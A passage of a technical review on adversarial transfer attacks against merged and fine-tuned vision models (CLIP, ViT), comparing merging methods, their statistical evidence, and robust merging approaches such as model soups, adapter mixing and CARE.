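If the shared weakness comes from pretraining, an attack on a pretrained model should also work on models that people fine-tune from it, without any merging. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, tested this with vision transformers, the type of network that ViT-B/32 belongs to. They used three models pretrained on ImageNet in different ways:

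- AugReg, which learned from labelled images;
- DINO, which learned to give similar features to different views of an image;
- MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of an image.

They fine-tuned each on ten datasets, including the cars, textures and house numbers that Gangwal and Sharma also used.

Their attack, called DTA, targets features instead of labels, so the attacker doesn't need to know the fine-tuned model's categories. A vision transformer represents an image as a list of tokens, each a set of numbers that mostly describes one patch. DTA changes the image so that the tokens at some layer of the pretrained model point in different directions from those of the original. It works as follows:

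1. Attack the first layer and stop if the average cosine between old and new tokens falls below 0.25.
2. Otherwise, attack all the layers from about a third of the way up to the top at once.
3. Find the four layers whose tokens changed most, and attack those four again from the beginning.

The average success rate on fully fine-tuned models was 93.1%, with a budget of 10/255, smaller than Gangwal and Sharma's. The success rate in this study is the share of test images that the model gets wrong under attack. It includes images the model would have got wrong without the attack, which inflates the rate on difficult datasets.

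Transfer was weaker in some cases. Attacks built on DINO succeeded only 37.1% of the time on the model fine-tuned for house numbers, and attacks from all three pretrained models succeeded least often on that dataset. In Gangwal and Sharma's study, the house-number component was also the hardest to fool with attacks built on the pretrained model. Fine-tuning on cropped digits may change more of what a model learned from general photographs. Model size may also matter. In a comparison of AugReg models on four datasets, the average success rate was 93.1% for a small network and 75.3% for a large one.

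The attack also weakened models for other kinds of tasks. When Zheng and colleagues attacked an object detector fine-tuned from MAE, its score on a standard precision measure fell from 51.5 to 35.6. A model that labels every pixel of an image did much worse, falling from 48.1 to 15.5 on a different measure.

Comparing fine-tuning methods tests the role of shared weights more directly. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. LoRA and AdaptFormer, two parameter-efficient methods, freeze the pretrained weights and train small additions, so more of the original model remains. Average attack success rates were slightly higher with these methods, at 95.2% and 95.3%, than with full fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues concluded that parameter-efficient methods leave models more vulnerable.

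The DTA results support this for only one of the pretrained models. For DINO, the average success rate rose from 88.1% with full fine-tuning to 94.3% with LoRA and 95.9% with AdaptFormer. The average barely changed for MAE, and it fell for AugReg, from 96.4% to 95.8% and 95.2%. But most of these rates are so close to 100% that they had little room to increase. The pattern is clearer with PAP, an older and weaker attack that applies one fixed perturbation to every image. PAP succeeded 50.7% of the time after full fine-tuning, 63.2% with LoRA and 66.5% with AdaptFormer.

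These results complicate the comparison between merged models and their components. Gangwal and Sharma's gradient attacks aim at labels, and the best of those built on the pretrained model fooled separate components only about 50% of the time. An attack on features might do much better. If it fooled nearly all the separate components too, the extra vulnerability that merging seems to cause would mostly disappear, because the unmerged models would be no safer. Zheng and colleagues used different pretrained models and scored success differently, so their 93% can't simply replace the 50%. Running DTA on the CLIP components and merges would settle whether merging adds vulnerability to feature attacks.

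Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned a network whose pretraining had included adversarial examples. With the same budget, attacks succeeded well under 30% of the time on the fully fine-tuned models and under 45% of the time on those fine-tuned with LoRA. This is consistent with fine-tuned models inheriting the weakness from the pretrained model, though this network also had a different architecture from the others in the study.

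## Which merging methods leave a model most exposed?

Weight averaging leaves a merged model most exposed to an attacker who has only the public pretrained model. If the attacker has the right component, AdaMerging leaves the model slightly more exposed than weight averaging does. Task arithmetic has the lowest average attack success rate in both cases, but under the strongest attack its advantage almost disappears when the attacker has the right component.

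These averages over the seven datasets, calculated from the results that Gangwal and Sharma published, cover the four basic methods without representation surgery:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Pretrained surrogate, NI-FGSM (%) | Pretrained surrogate, all five attacks (%) | Component surrogate, NI-FGSM (%) | Component surrogate, all five attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 66.2 | 76.3 | 61.2 | 93.6 | 83.0 |
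| Task arithmetic | 73.1 | 63.9 | 42.1 | 93.5 | 78.5 |
| TIES-Merging | 74.3 | 68.7 | 51.0 | 94.2 | 81.7 |
| AdaMerging | 79.1 | 64.7 | 49.5 | 94.9 | 84.1 |

Gangwal and Sharma mostly pool the two surrogates when they rank the methods. They tested three hypotheses:

- Stronger merging methods make transfer attacks more successful.
- Representation surgery makes attacks built on the pretrained model less successful and attacks built on a component more successful.
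- Weight averaging makes transfer attacks more successful than any other method does, although it is the least accurate.

### How the tests work

Each test compares two merged models using the same attack, dataset and surrogate. For instance, PGD examples built on the pretrained model changed AdaMerging's prediction on 57.15% of traffic signs and task arithmetic's on 39.25%, a difference of 17.9 points. Two surrogates, seven datasets and five attacks give 70 such differences for each pair of methods.

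Gangwal and Sharma used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for most samples. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and tests whether the positive differences make up more of the total rank than expected by chance. The effect size r counts as small from 0.1, medium from 0.3 and large from 0.5. Where the differences looked normally distributed, they used a paired t-test and reported Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation.

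A large r doesn't mean a large difference in attack success. A method that came out ahead by a tenth of a point in all 70 comparisons would get the highest possible r, about 0.87.

### Are stronger methods more exposed?

AdaMerging is clearly more exposed than task arithmetic. Without surgery, its attack success rate is higher in 61 of the 70 comparisons, by 6.4 points on average (r = 0.77). When both models have surgery, r is 0.82.

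The result against TIES-Merging is much weaker, with r = 0.25, or 0.28 with surgery. The average difference is only 0.4 points because the two surrogates give opposite results. AdaMerging's rate is 1.5 points lower than TIES-Merging's when the attacker has the pretrained model and 2.4 points higher when the attacker has the component.

Gangwal and Sharma also tested each attack separately. AdaMerging was not significantly more exposed than TIES-Merging under any of them, with or without surgery. Without surgery, it was significantly more exposed than task arithmetic under four of the five attacks. The exception was NI-FGSM, the strongest attack (p = 0.19).

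They explain the pattern by the target's accuracy. They write that earlier work linked higher transferability to similar decision boundaries and to a more accurate target, and that stronger merging produces a more accurate target. For the link to accuracy, they cite a 2020 paper by Wu and Zhu. In an earlier preprint of that work, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Wu, Zhu and colleagues varied the accuracy of the surrogate instead. They attacked one ImageNet network, VGG-19, from many others and found that accurate surrogates with relatively few parameters worked best. Because the target was fixed, that experiment gives little evidence about whether a more accurate target is easier to fool.

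The claim also appears to conflict with the earlier poster by Gangwal and Sharma, where a stronger method did not raise the attack success rate in 15 of 24 cases. But both results could hold if the weaker method in the poster was weight averaging, because we would then also expect a fall from the larger study's results.

### What representation surgery changes

Surgery corrects only the model's final features, which for ViT-B/32 are 512 numbers. In *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging*, each task's module estimates how these features differ from the component's by compressing them to 16 numbers and expanding those back to 512.

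Gangwal and Sharma argue that the correction moves the merged model's decision boundaries toward the component's, because the two models share a final classifier. Attacks built on the component should then transfer better, and attacks built on the pretrained model should transfer less well because the boundaries move away from that model's.

The results mostly agree. These are the average changes in attack success when the four basic methods gain surgery, calculated from the published tables:

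| Attack | Pretrained surrogate (points) | Component surrogate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| NI-FGSM | −3.8 | +1.5 |
| PGD | −6.1 | +1.8 |
| I-FGSM | −5.5 | +1.2 |
| TI-FGSM | −5.5 | +1.1 |
| FGSM | −5.6 | −2.5 |

With the pretrained surrogate, the fall was significant for every attack, and the pooled effect was large (r = 0.81). With the component, the rise was significant for NI-FGSM, PGD and I-FGSM but not for TI-FGSM, and FGSM produced a fall. Gangwal and Sharma also report a large pooled effect here (r = 0.66), but they left out FGSM and TI-FGSM after finding that those two results were not significant. Pooling only the significant results is bound to give a larger effect. With all five attacks included, r is 0.34.

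They attribute FGSM's result to the attack being weak, but their theory suggests a better explanation. If surgery makes a merged model behave more like the component, the merged model should also gain whatever resistance the component has. FGSM changes the traffic-sign component's answer only 44.7% of the time, even with full access to its weights. On traffic signs, surgery lowered the merged models' average rate under FGSM from 55.0% to 43.6%, close to the component's. That dataset accounts for most of the average fall.

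Satellite images are the clearest case in favour of the theory. *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging* reports that surgery reduced the distance between task arithmetic's features and the component's from 0.30 to 0.13. In the attack study, surgery on the same kind of merge raised NI-FGSM's success rate from 90.2% to 98.7% when the surrogate was the component and lowered it from 76.1% to 60.6% when the surrogate was the pretrained model. But this dataset accounts for more than half of NI-FGSM's average rise with the component, so the effect is small on the other datasets.

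Surgery therefore looks worthwhile for most owners. It adds 7 to 16 points of accuracy, and under NI-FGSM it lowers the overall attack success rate unless more than about 71% of attackers have the component. Surgery does increase the risk from strong attackers, as Gangwal and Sharma stress, but by less than two points on average for each attack.

A more thorough correction might have a bigger effect. *SurgeryV2* found a mismatch with the components in every layer, and its newer method also corrects the inner layers. By the same reasoning, this should help attackers who have a component and hinder those who have only the pretrained model, but Gangwal and Sharma tested only the original surgery.

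### Why the least accurate method looks worst

Weight averaging left models more exposed than all three alternatives in the pooled tests, with effect sizes of r = 0.81 against task arithmetic, 0.71 against TIES-Merging and 0.44 against AdaMerging. With surgery applied to all the models, the effect sizes were 0.82, 0.74 and 0.59.

This seems to contradict the claim that stronger methods are more exposed, since weight averaging, the least accurate method, should then be the safest. Both results can hold only because the test of stronger methods compares AdaMerging with just task arithmetic and TIES-Merging. When weight averaging is included, accuracy doesn't predict exposure.

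Separating the results by surrogate explains most of the conflict. When the pretrained model is the surrogate, weight averaging has the highest attack success rate of the four methods in all 35 combinations of dataset and attack. When the component is the surrogate, weight averaging has the highest rate in only nine of the 35, compared with 22 for AdaMerging and four for TIES-Merging.

Under NI-FGSM with the component as the surrogate, weight averaging is the least exposed method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and house numbers, and the most exposed only on cars and textures. The pooled tests combine large differences from one surrogate with small, mixed differences from the other, and the large differences dominate the ranks.

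Weight averaging's higher attack success rate could come partly from its low accuracy, because the study counts any changed label as a success, even if the original label was wrong. But accuracy can't explain all of the difference. With PGD and the pretrained surrogate, weight averaging must have lost a larger share of its correct answers than task arithmetic did on handwritten digits, satellite images and house numbers, no matter which answers the attack changed. With NI-FGSM, the published figures prove this only for handwritten digits.

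An owner has little reason to choose plain weight averaging over a stronger method. AdaMerging with surgery is about 20 points more accurate than averaging. NI-FGSM examples built on the pretrained model fool it 63% of the time, compared with 76% for averaging. Examples built on the component fool it 96% of the time, compared with 94% for averaging. Task arithmetic with surgery is less exposed than AdaMerging with surgery, at 58% and 95%, but about three points less accurate.

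### The gradient-centre explanation

Gangwal and Sharma explain the result with a geometric argument about gradients. Take the gradient of each component's loss at an image, scale each one to length 1, and call the results u₁, …, u_T. Their mean is

ū = (u₁ + … + u_T) / T

Now let x be the merged model's gradient, also scaled to length 1. The cosine between two vectors of length 1 is their dot product, so the average cosine between the merged model's gradient and the components' gradients is

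(x · u₁ + … + x · u_T) / T = x · ū ≤ |ū|

The two sides are equal only when x points in the same direction as ū. The paper's lemma, that no other direction is better aligned with the components on average, is correct.

To apply it, they need the weight-averaged model's gradient to point roughly along ū. They infer this from Zhou and colleagues' finding that averaging weights roughly averages features, which would make the merged model similar to an ensemble. They argue that other scaling coefficients move the gradient away from the centre.

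The inference has a gap even if the merged model is a perfect ensemble. Averaging the components' outputs averages their output gradients without normalizing them, so components that respond more strongly to the image contribute more, whereas the lemma gives each component equal weight. The loss is also not a linear function of the outputs, so the gradient of the ensemble's loss need not equal the average of the separate loss gradients.

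Their measurements suggest that the gap is large. They calculated the cosine between each merged model's gradient and the central direction ū. If their approximation held, the cosine would be close to 1 for weight averaging. The mean for weight averaging was 0.0283, an angle of about 88 degrees, compared with 0.0087 for the other methods. The difference is statistically significant (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶), but weight averaging's gradient is still almost perpendicular to the direction the approximation predicts.

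They also measured the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, which had a mean of 0.083 for weight averaging and 0.009 for the other methods. This is better evidence, since a ninefold difference in alignment could matter with a large perturbation budget. But they report one figure for both surrogates combined, so we can't tell which surrogate is better aligned with the weight-averaged model.

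The lemma implies that the average cosine with the components equals the first measurement, 0.0283, times the length of ū, which can't exceed 1. If the two measurements used similar images, weight averaging's average alignment with its components should therefore be no more than about 0.03. The surrogates' 0.083 is well above that, so the extra alignment must come from the pretrained model, the component that matches the task, or both.

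The lemma also doesn't cover the attacks where weight averaging does worst. It describes alignment with the components and leaves out the pretrained model. It also doesn't describe an attacker who has the matching component, because the direction with the best average alignment can be a poor match for any particular component. Testing the lemma directly would require attacking traffic signs with examples built on the texture component, the car component and so on.

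Similarity alone can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer often isn't. Wu and colleagues found that iterated attacks built on the network DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while attacks in the reverse direction succeeded 15.9% of the time. The gap was larger in the merging study. On handwritten digits, I-FGSM examples built on the pretrained model changed the component's answer 0.07% of the time, while examples built on the component changed the pretrained model's answer 94.58% of the time.

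A merging method could also leave models more exposed because they react more strongly to any perturbation. The formula that Demontis and colleagues derived multiplies the cosine by the size of the target's gradient, which measures this sensitivity, but Gangwal and Sharma report no gradient sizes.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

A simpler explanation is that weight averaging keeps the merged model closest to the pretrained model, as in the earlier linear example. This would explain why the merged model's extra exposure is mainly to attackers who have the pretrained model.

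It could also explain why AdaMerging is more exposed than task arithmetic. Under PGD, the gap between them is 12.5 points with the pretrained surrogate and 2.5 points with the component. Yang and colleagues published the coefficients that the simplest version of AdaMerging learned for eight tasks. They range from 0.14 for cars to 0.40 for traffic signs and average 0.25, less than the 0.3 that worked best for task arithmetic.

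Suppose that the eight task vectors are equally long and perpendicular to one another. The merged model's distance from the pretrained model, in units of one task vector's length, is then the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients:

- weight averaging: 0.125 × √8 = 0.35
- AdaMerging: 0.75
- task arithmetic: 0.3 × √8 = 0.85

The order matches the average success rates with the pretrained surrogate (61%, 49% and 42%). The layer-by-layer version of AdaMerging probably stays even closer to the pretrained model in the early layers, because Yang and colleagues found that it generally learns smaller coefficients for those layers than for later ones. They suggest that early layers hold general features useful for every task. That version's published accuracy also matches Gangwal and Sharma's model better.

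The match is only suggestive, since the coefficients come from a different merge of eight tasks. It also doesn't hold for handwritten digits, where AdaMerging was less exposed than task arithmetic under all five attacks from the pretrained model, even though its published coefficient is only 0.20.

Nearness to the pretrained model and nearness to the centre of the components are also hard to separate, because averaging produces both. Reporting the gradient cosines separately for each surrogate would help, as would varying λ in small steps from zero to 0.4 with the same components. If nearness to the pretrained model is what matters, attacks from that model should weaken steadily as λ grows, with no special change at λ = 1/7.

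### How far to trust the ranking

The smallest p-values in the study, such as 7 × 10⁻¹¹ for AdaMerging against task arithmetic, overstate the evidence because they assume the 70 differences are independent. All 70 compare the same two merged models, and PGD and I-FGSM are nearly the same attack, so their results tend to agree. Gangwal and Sharma corrected for running many tests, but that correction doesn't account for the dependence between differences.

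A more cautious check is to average the ten differences for each dataset, which leaves seven averages. AdaMerging is more exposed than task arithmetic on all seven datasets, which would happen once in 128 times if each result were a fair coin toss. It is more exposed than TIES-Merging on five, one of them by about a hundredth of a point. Five or more would happen by chance 23% of the time, so that difference may well be chance.

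The same check supports reporting the weight-averaging result separately for each surrogate. Weight averaging is more exposed than AdaMerging on all seven datasets when the attacker has the pretrained model, but AdaMerging is more exposed on five of the seven when the attacker has the component.

Gangwal and Sharma say their test of weight averaging was exploratory. They noticed while running the other tests that the method was an outlier, then tested it on the same data, which makes a positive result more likely. They don't say whether their hypothesis about stronger methods originally included weight averaging. If they excluded it after seeing the results, their test of that hypothesis was partly exploratory too.

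The pooled results for weight averaging also appear to contain an error. The paper defines 70 differences for each comparison, but the reported statistics and p-values fit a sample of 56, as if one of the five attacks were missing. This is unlikely to change the direction of the result, because the pretrained-surrogate comparisons are so consistent.

Even the seven-dataset check can't show whether another set of components would give the same ranking. Weight averaging's high exposure to attacks from the pretrained model is the finding most likely to hold up, because it appears under every attack on every dataset and has a plausible cause. The order of the other three methods is much less certain.

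## Can a merged model be made robust, and at what cost?

A merged model can resist adversarial examples if the models that go into it already do. Merging can then combine different kinds of robustness and let the owner adjust the balance between them. But the components need adversarial training first, which takes extra compute, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary images. Defences added to a merge of ordinary components need less compute, but the ones Gangwal and Sharma tried did little against transfer attacks.

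Adversarial training means attacking a model throughout its training and teaching it to answer correctly anyway. For each training image x with label y, the developer looks for the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about eleven times as much compute, because the developer computes ten gradients for the attack and one for the update.

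Studies of robust models usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly under attack. Unlike the attack success rate in Gangwal and Sharma's study, robust accuracy is unaffected when an attack changes one wrong answer to another. In the three studies below that merge robust image models, the attacker has all of the target model's weights, which makes the test harder than a transfer attack.

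### Combining models that resist different attacks

A model trained to resist one kind of perturbation often remains easy to fool with another. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested whether merging could combine resistance to three kinds, which differ in how they measure the size of a change:

- ℓ∞ limits the largest change to any pixel value, as in Gangwal and Sharma's attacks.
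- ℓ2 limits the overall length of the perturbation.
- ℓ1 limits the sum of all the changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 128/255 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. An ℓ1 attacker could switch 12 of an image's 3,072 values from fully dark to fully bright. An ℓ∞ attacker could change each value by at most 8/255, but could do so to all of them, for a total change of about 96.

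Croce and colleagues first trained a network from scratch to resist one of the three attacks, which took 200 passes through the data. They then fine-tuned copies of it to resist the other two, which took only ten passes each. Such short fine-tuning does not work well when it starts from an ordinary network. Finally, they merged the models with an affine combination, a weighted sum whose weights add up to one:

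θ_merged = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_nθ_n, with w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n = 1

If θ₁ is the robust network that the others started from, the same formula can also be written as

θ_merged = θ₁ + w₂(θ₂ − θ₁) + … + w_n(θ_n − θ₁)

This is task arithmetic with a robust network in place of the ordinary pretrained model. The merge keeps the robust starting weights in full and adds a fraction of each change made by fine-tuning. Gangwal and Sharma attacked merges built from ordinary CLIP, so the starting weights that all the merged models shared were fragile.

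With two models, changing the proportion of each in the mixture gradually shifted robustness from one kind of attack to the other. When the two kinds were similar (ℓ2 with ℓ∞ or ℓ1), some mixtures resisted an attack better than the model trained specifically against it. The most different pair, ℓ∞ and ℓ1, was harder to combine. Training one model against both attacks gave better results than any mixture of two models trained against one attack each.

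Croce and colleagues also measured how well mixtures of three models resist all three attacks at once, counting an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. The best mixture scored 42.0% on CIFAR-10, about five points below the 47.2% scored by MAX, a joint training method that attacks each image in all three ways and trains on whichever attack does the most damage. The best mixture left out the ℓ2 model, which fits earlier evidence that resisting the two extreme norms is enough.

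The soup saved little training, since the joint method also needed only ten passes of fine-tuning from a robust network. The soup's advantage is flexibility. An owner of the separate models can change the balance between attacks by picking new mixing weights, whereas a jointly trained model needs another round of training. If a new kind of attack appears, the owner can fine-tune one more copy and add it to the mixture.

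### Negative weights

The weights in an affine combination can be negative. Take a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and a copy fine-tuned against ℓ2 attacks, and mix them as

wθ_∞ + (1 − w)θ_∞→2 = θ_∞ + (1 − w)(θ_∞→2 − θ_∞)

With w = 0.9, the mixture adds a tenth of the change that fine-tuning made. On CIFAR-10, this mixture resisted ℓ∞ attacks better than the original ℓ∞ network. On ImageNet, the best w was above 1, which makes the second weight negative. The mixture then subtracts part of the change, so it lies beyond the original network rather than between it and the ℓ2 model. This is called extrapolation.

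Croce and colleagues also used extrapolation for natural shifts in data. They mixed four versions of a vision transformer, three robust and one ordinary, and tried 460 combinations with weights between −0.4 and 1.4. For each test set, they chose the combination that did best on about 1,000 labelled images. In one test set, each picture combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, and the correct answer is the shape's category. The best combinations on this set all gave the ordinary model a weight of −0.4, the lowest value allowed. The chosen mixture scored 67.03%, compared with 59.45% for the robust network alone and 30.47% for an ordinary one. They suggest that subtracting the ordinary model reduces reliance on texture.

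This flexibility depends on having labelled examples of the shift. A single mixture chosen to do well on all eight test sets averaged 59.46%, compared with 64.24% when each set had its own mixture. Choosing a good mixture reliably took only 100 images.

### Mixing ordinary and robust models

Merging an ordinary model with a robust one is an obvious way to try to get a model that is both accurate on ordinary images and hard to fool. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) found in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* that this works when the two models share nearly all their weights but fails completely when they were trained separately.

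Their successful version is a single vision transformer, ViT-B/16, trained on ordinary and adversarial ImageNet images together. The two kinds of image use the same network except for an adapter, a small set of weights that each kind has for itself. The adapter can be as small as one token, a list of 768 numbers that the network processes alongside the image, out of 86 million weights in total. Write ψ for the shared weights and φ_clean and φ_adv for the two adapters. Training minimises

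α · loss(x; ψ, φ_clean) + (1 − α) · max over δ of loss(x + δ; ψ, φ_adv)

where α sets the importance of ordinary images. The adapters turned out to be essential. When ordinary and adversarial images shared every weight, the network ended up with a robust accuracy of 0%.

With α = 0.4, the network scored 83.76% on ordinary images using the clean adapter. Using the adversarial adapter, it scored 78.25% on ordinary images and 52.19% under attack with a budget of 4/255. A user would have to know which kind of image is coming to pick the right adapter, so Rebuffi and colleagues averaged the two:

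φ = βφ_clean + (1 − β)φ_adv

As β rises from 0 to 1, accuracy on ordinary images rises smoothly and robust accuracy falls smoothly. They then tried the same averaging on two complete networks that they had trained separately from scratch, one on ordinary images and the other on adversarial ones:

| Weight on the ordinary model (β) | Shared network, ordinary images (%) | Separate networks, ordinary images (%) | Separate networks, under attack (%) |
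|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.25 | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| 0.1 | 78.63 | 28.72 | 8.56 |
| 0.5 | 81.49 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 83.69 | 78.56 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 83.76 | 82.64 | 0.00 |

An even mixture of the separate networks classifies 0.14% of ordinary images correctly, barely better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Giving the ordinary network a weight of 0.1 eliminates most of the robust network's accuracy and robustness.

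Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. Suppose a network computes two features of an image, p and q, and scores the image as p − q. In network A, the first unit computes p, the second computes q, and the output layer multiplies them by 1 and −1. Network B swaps the two units, so its output weights are −1 and 1. The two networks give identical scores, but averaging their weights makes both units compute (p + q)/2 and sets both output weights to 0, so the averaged network gives every image a score of 0.

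Networks trained from different random starting points can organise their features in different places, and averaging their weights position by position then mixes unrelated features. In other words, they lack linear mode connectivity. Adapters avoid this problem because the networks are identical outside them. Rebuffi and colleagues offer this explanation as intuition and say they have no theory to support it.

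The models don't have to share so many weights, though. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned a robust vision transformer on ordinary ImageNet images, changing all its weights, and could still mix the result smoothly with the robust original. A common starting point seems to be enough, at least after short fine-tuning.

An ensemble of the two modes balanced ordinary and robust accuracy somewhat better than the soup did, but used twice the compute per image.

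### Mixing adapters for each text

Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, applied adapter mixing to text classifiers. They added small trainable modules, called adapters, to two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and trained one set on ordinary text and another on adversarial text. In adversarial text, an attack has swapped words or altered characters to change the model's answer while mostly keeping the meaning.

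Their method, AdpMixup, chooses a new mixture for each input. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction is spread over the possible labels. The model with clean adapters should be confident about ordinary text and unsure about adversarial text. If H is the entropy of its prediction, the first estimate of the clean adapters' share is

(H_max − H) / (H_max − H_min)

where the maximum and minimum come from 100 ordinary training examples. The method averages this with a similar estimate from the adversarial adapters, and mixes the two sets in the resulting proportion.

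These are the average results for RoBERTa on five tasks, against attacks that replace words and that the developer knew about in advance:

| Method | Ordinary text (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary text only | 91.7 | 49.7 |
| Trained on adversarial text only | 55.7 | 69.8 |
| Trained on both | 89.8 | 65.6 |
| Average of two whole models | 77.1 | 59.8 |
| Average of two sets of adapters | 90.6 | 66.7 |
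| AdpMixup | 91.6 | 71.4 |

Averaging adapters worked much better than averaging whole models, as the image results would suggest. Plain adapter averaging did slightly better than training one model on both kinds of text. Choosing the mixture for each input improved robustness by another 4.7 points, with almost no loss on ordinary text.

That last gain requires three predictions for each input, one from the clean adapters, one from the adversarial adapters and one from the mixture, so the method gives up the main practical advantage of a merged model. The mixing rule may also be open to attack. Some altered texts might make the clean model confident in a wrong answer, and the rule would then give more weight to the adapters that the attack fools.

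### Training two robust versions of CLIP together

More recently, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, merged robust versions of CLIP itself. Their method, CARE, combines two ways of making CLIP robust:

- TeCoA trains CLIP to match an attacked image with the correct category name. It does best on the categories used in training.
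- FARE trains CLIP to compute nearly the same features for an attacked image as the original CLIP computes for the unaltered one. It needs no labels, and its robustness carries over better to new datasets.

The simplest approach would be to train one model each way and average them. Nguyen and colleagues say that this is unstable, because models trained for different goals drift apart. They therefore train both at once, calling them the alignment expert (based on TeCoA) and the invariance expert (based on FARE), and update a third, merged model after every step:

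θ_CARE ← βθ_CARE + (1 − β)[γθ_align + (1 − γ)θ_inv]

They set γ = 0.5, which gives the two experts equal weight, and β = 0.999, so each step moves the merged model a thousandth of the way toward the experts' average. Training runs for 20,000 steps, and the last 700 contribute about half of the final merged weights. Users run only the merged model.

To limit drift, each expert's loss has an extra term. The alignment expert's term trains it to compute features for unaltered images that point in the same direction as the invariance expert's features. The invariance expert's term does the same for category scores, matching their direction to that of the alignment expert's scores. The experts also share the first five steps of each attack and then take five more steps separately, which reduces computation.

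Nguyen and colleagues show mathematically that the extra terms pull the experts together. If the experts' weights differ by a small amount Δθ, the gradient of each extra term is approximately a matrix H times Δθ, so the pull grows with the distance. The argument assumes that the experts are already close, and the terms exert no pull in directions that don't affect the outputs for unaltered images. Two experts could therefore move apart in those directions and respond differently to attacks.

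These are the results for ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP network than the one in Gangwal and Sharma's study. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a budget of 4/255:

| Model | ImageNet, no attack (%) | ImageNet, under attack (%) | 13 other datasets, no attack (%) | 13 other datasets, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
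| FARE | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 |
| CARE's alignment expert | 77.3 | 49.4 | 50.5 | 28.4 |
| CARE's invariance expert | 73.1 | 37.6 | 61.4 | 33.3 |
| CARE, merged | 78.1 | 47.1 | 62.2 | 34.5 |

The merged model beats both TeCoA and FARE in every column. On the 13 datasets it never trained on, it also beats the two experts it was made from. But it does worse than its alignment expert on ImageNet under attack. Most of its gain over TeCoA there must come from training the experts together, since the alignment expert alone scores five points more than TeCoA.

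Merging may not explain all of the other gains either. CARE averages weights over time as well as between the experts, and Croce and colleagues note earlier evidence that averaging one model's weights over the course of training improves both accuracy and robustness. The final experts in the table aren't averaged over time. Comparing CARE with a time-averaged version of each expert would separate the two effects.

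Without an attack, the robust model is still much less accurate than the original CLIP, averaging 62.2% on the 13 other datasets compared with 73.1%. Accuracy without an attack also falls when CARE replaces the image network in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. On one benchmark, it falls from 74.5% to 66.3%, while accuracy under attack rises from 0% to 34.8%.

The advantage also shrinks in a smaller network. With ViT-B/32, the network that Gangwal and Sharma used, CARE scored 25.4% on ImageNet under attack, less than TeCoA's 28.6%. It still scored higher on the other datasets, at 25.6% compared with TeCoA's 23.0%.

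An earlier method called Generalist deals with drift more bluntly. It trains one expert for ordinary accuracy and another for robustness, and periodically overwrites both with the merged model's weights. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this stops the experts from specialising. To test the idea, they replaced CARE's extra loss terms with overwriting every 1,000 steps, starting at step 8,000:

| Method (ViT-B/32) | ImageNet, no attack (%) | ImageNet, under attack (%) | Other datasets, no attack (%) | Other datasets, under attack (%) |
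|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the experts | 60.52 | 23.70 | 49.22 | 24.99 |
| CARE | 61.06 | 25.40 | 49.14 | 25.55 |

CARE performed slightly better under attack. Nguyen and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 1,000 images per dataset, so its 1.7-point lead on ImageNet amounts to 17 images. Repeated training runs could easily vary by that much. Overwriting seems to be a reasonable alternative, and it is simpler.

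The paper has no results for a plain average of separately trained TeCoA and FARE models, which would show how much damage drift does. Other studies give mixed evidence on whether such an average would work. Rebuffi and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch can't be averaged, but TeCoA and FARE both start from CLIP, and a common starting point was enough for Croce and colleagues to average their models.

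CARE takes 83 hours to train on four A100 processors, compared with 48 for TeCoA and 50 for FARE. That is less than training both separately, but ordinary merging requires no training. CARE also has to train the experts at the same time, so it can't be used by someone who downloads finished components. All four of these studies merge models trained on the same data for the same task, so they don't show whether seven robust components for seven different tasks would stay robust after merging.

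### Filters on an ordinary merge

An owner who has only ordinary components can instead try to clean up each image before the model processes it. Gangwal and Sharma argue that adversarial training is not an option after merging, because the owner has none of the tasks' training data. They tested four filters on all eight of their merged models, using the car dataset and NI-FGSM examples built on either the pretrained model or the car component:

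- Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to fewer brightness levels.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail.
- Small random noise, a defence called SND, blurs the exact pixel values.
- A crop ensemble cuts out and enlarges several parts of the image, runs the model on each and averages the predictions.

The first three made no significant difference to the attack success rate. The crop ensemble reduced it modestly, but required running the model 30 times for each image and made the model noticeably less accurate on unaltered images. Gangwal and Sharma consider it impractical. It would also use more computation than merging saves, since running all seven components separately takes only seven passes per image.

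The size of the perturbation probably explains much of this. Suppose bit-depth reduction leaves eight brightness levels, about 36 steps apart, and an attack raises a pixel by 16 steps. About 44% of the time, the pixel crosses into the next level and rounding increases the change to 36 steps. Otherwise, rounding removes the change. On average, the pixel still moves by 0.44 × 36, or about 16 steps, so much of the attack survives over a whole image. A much smaller change would often fail to cross a boundary, but by the same arithmetic its average effect would survive too.

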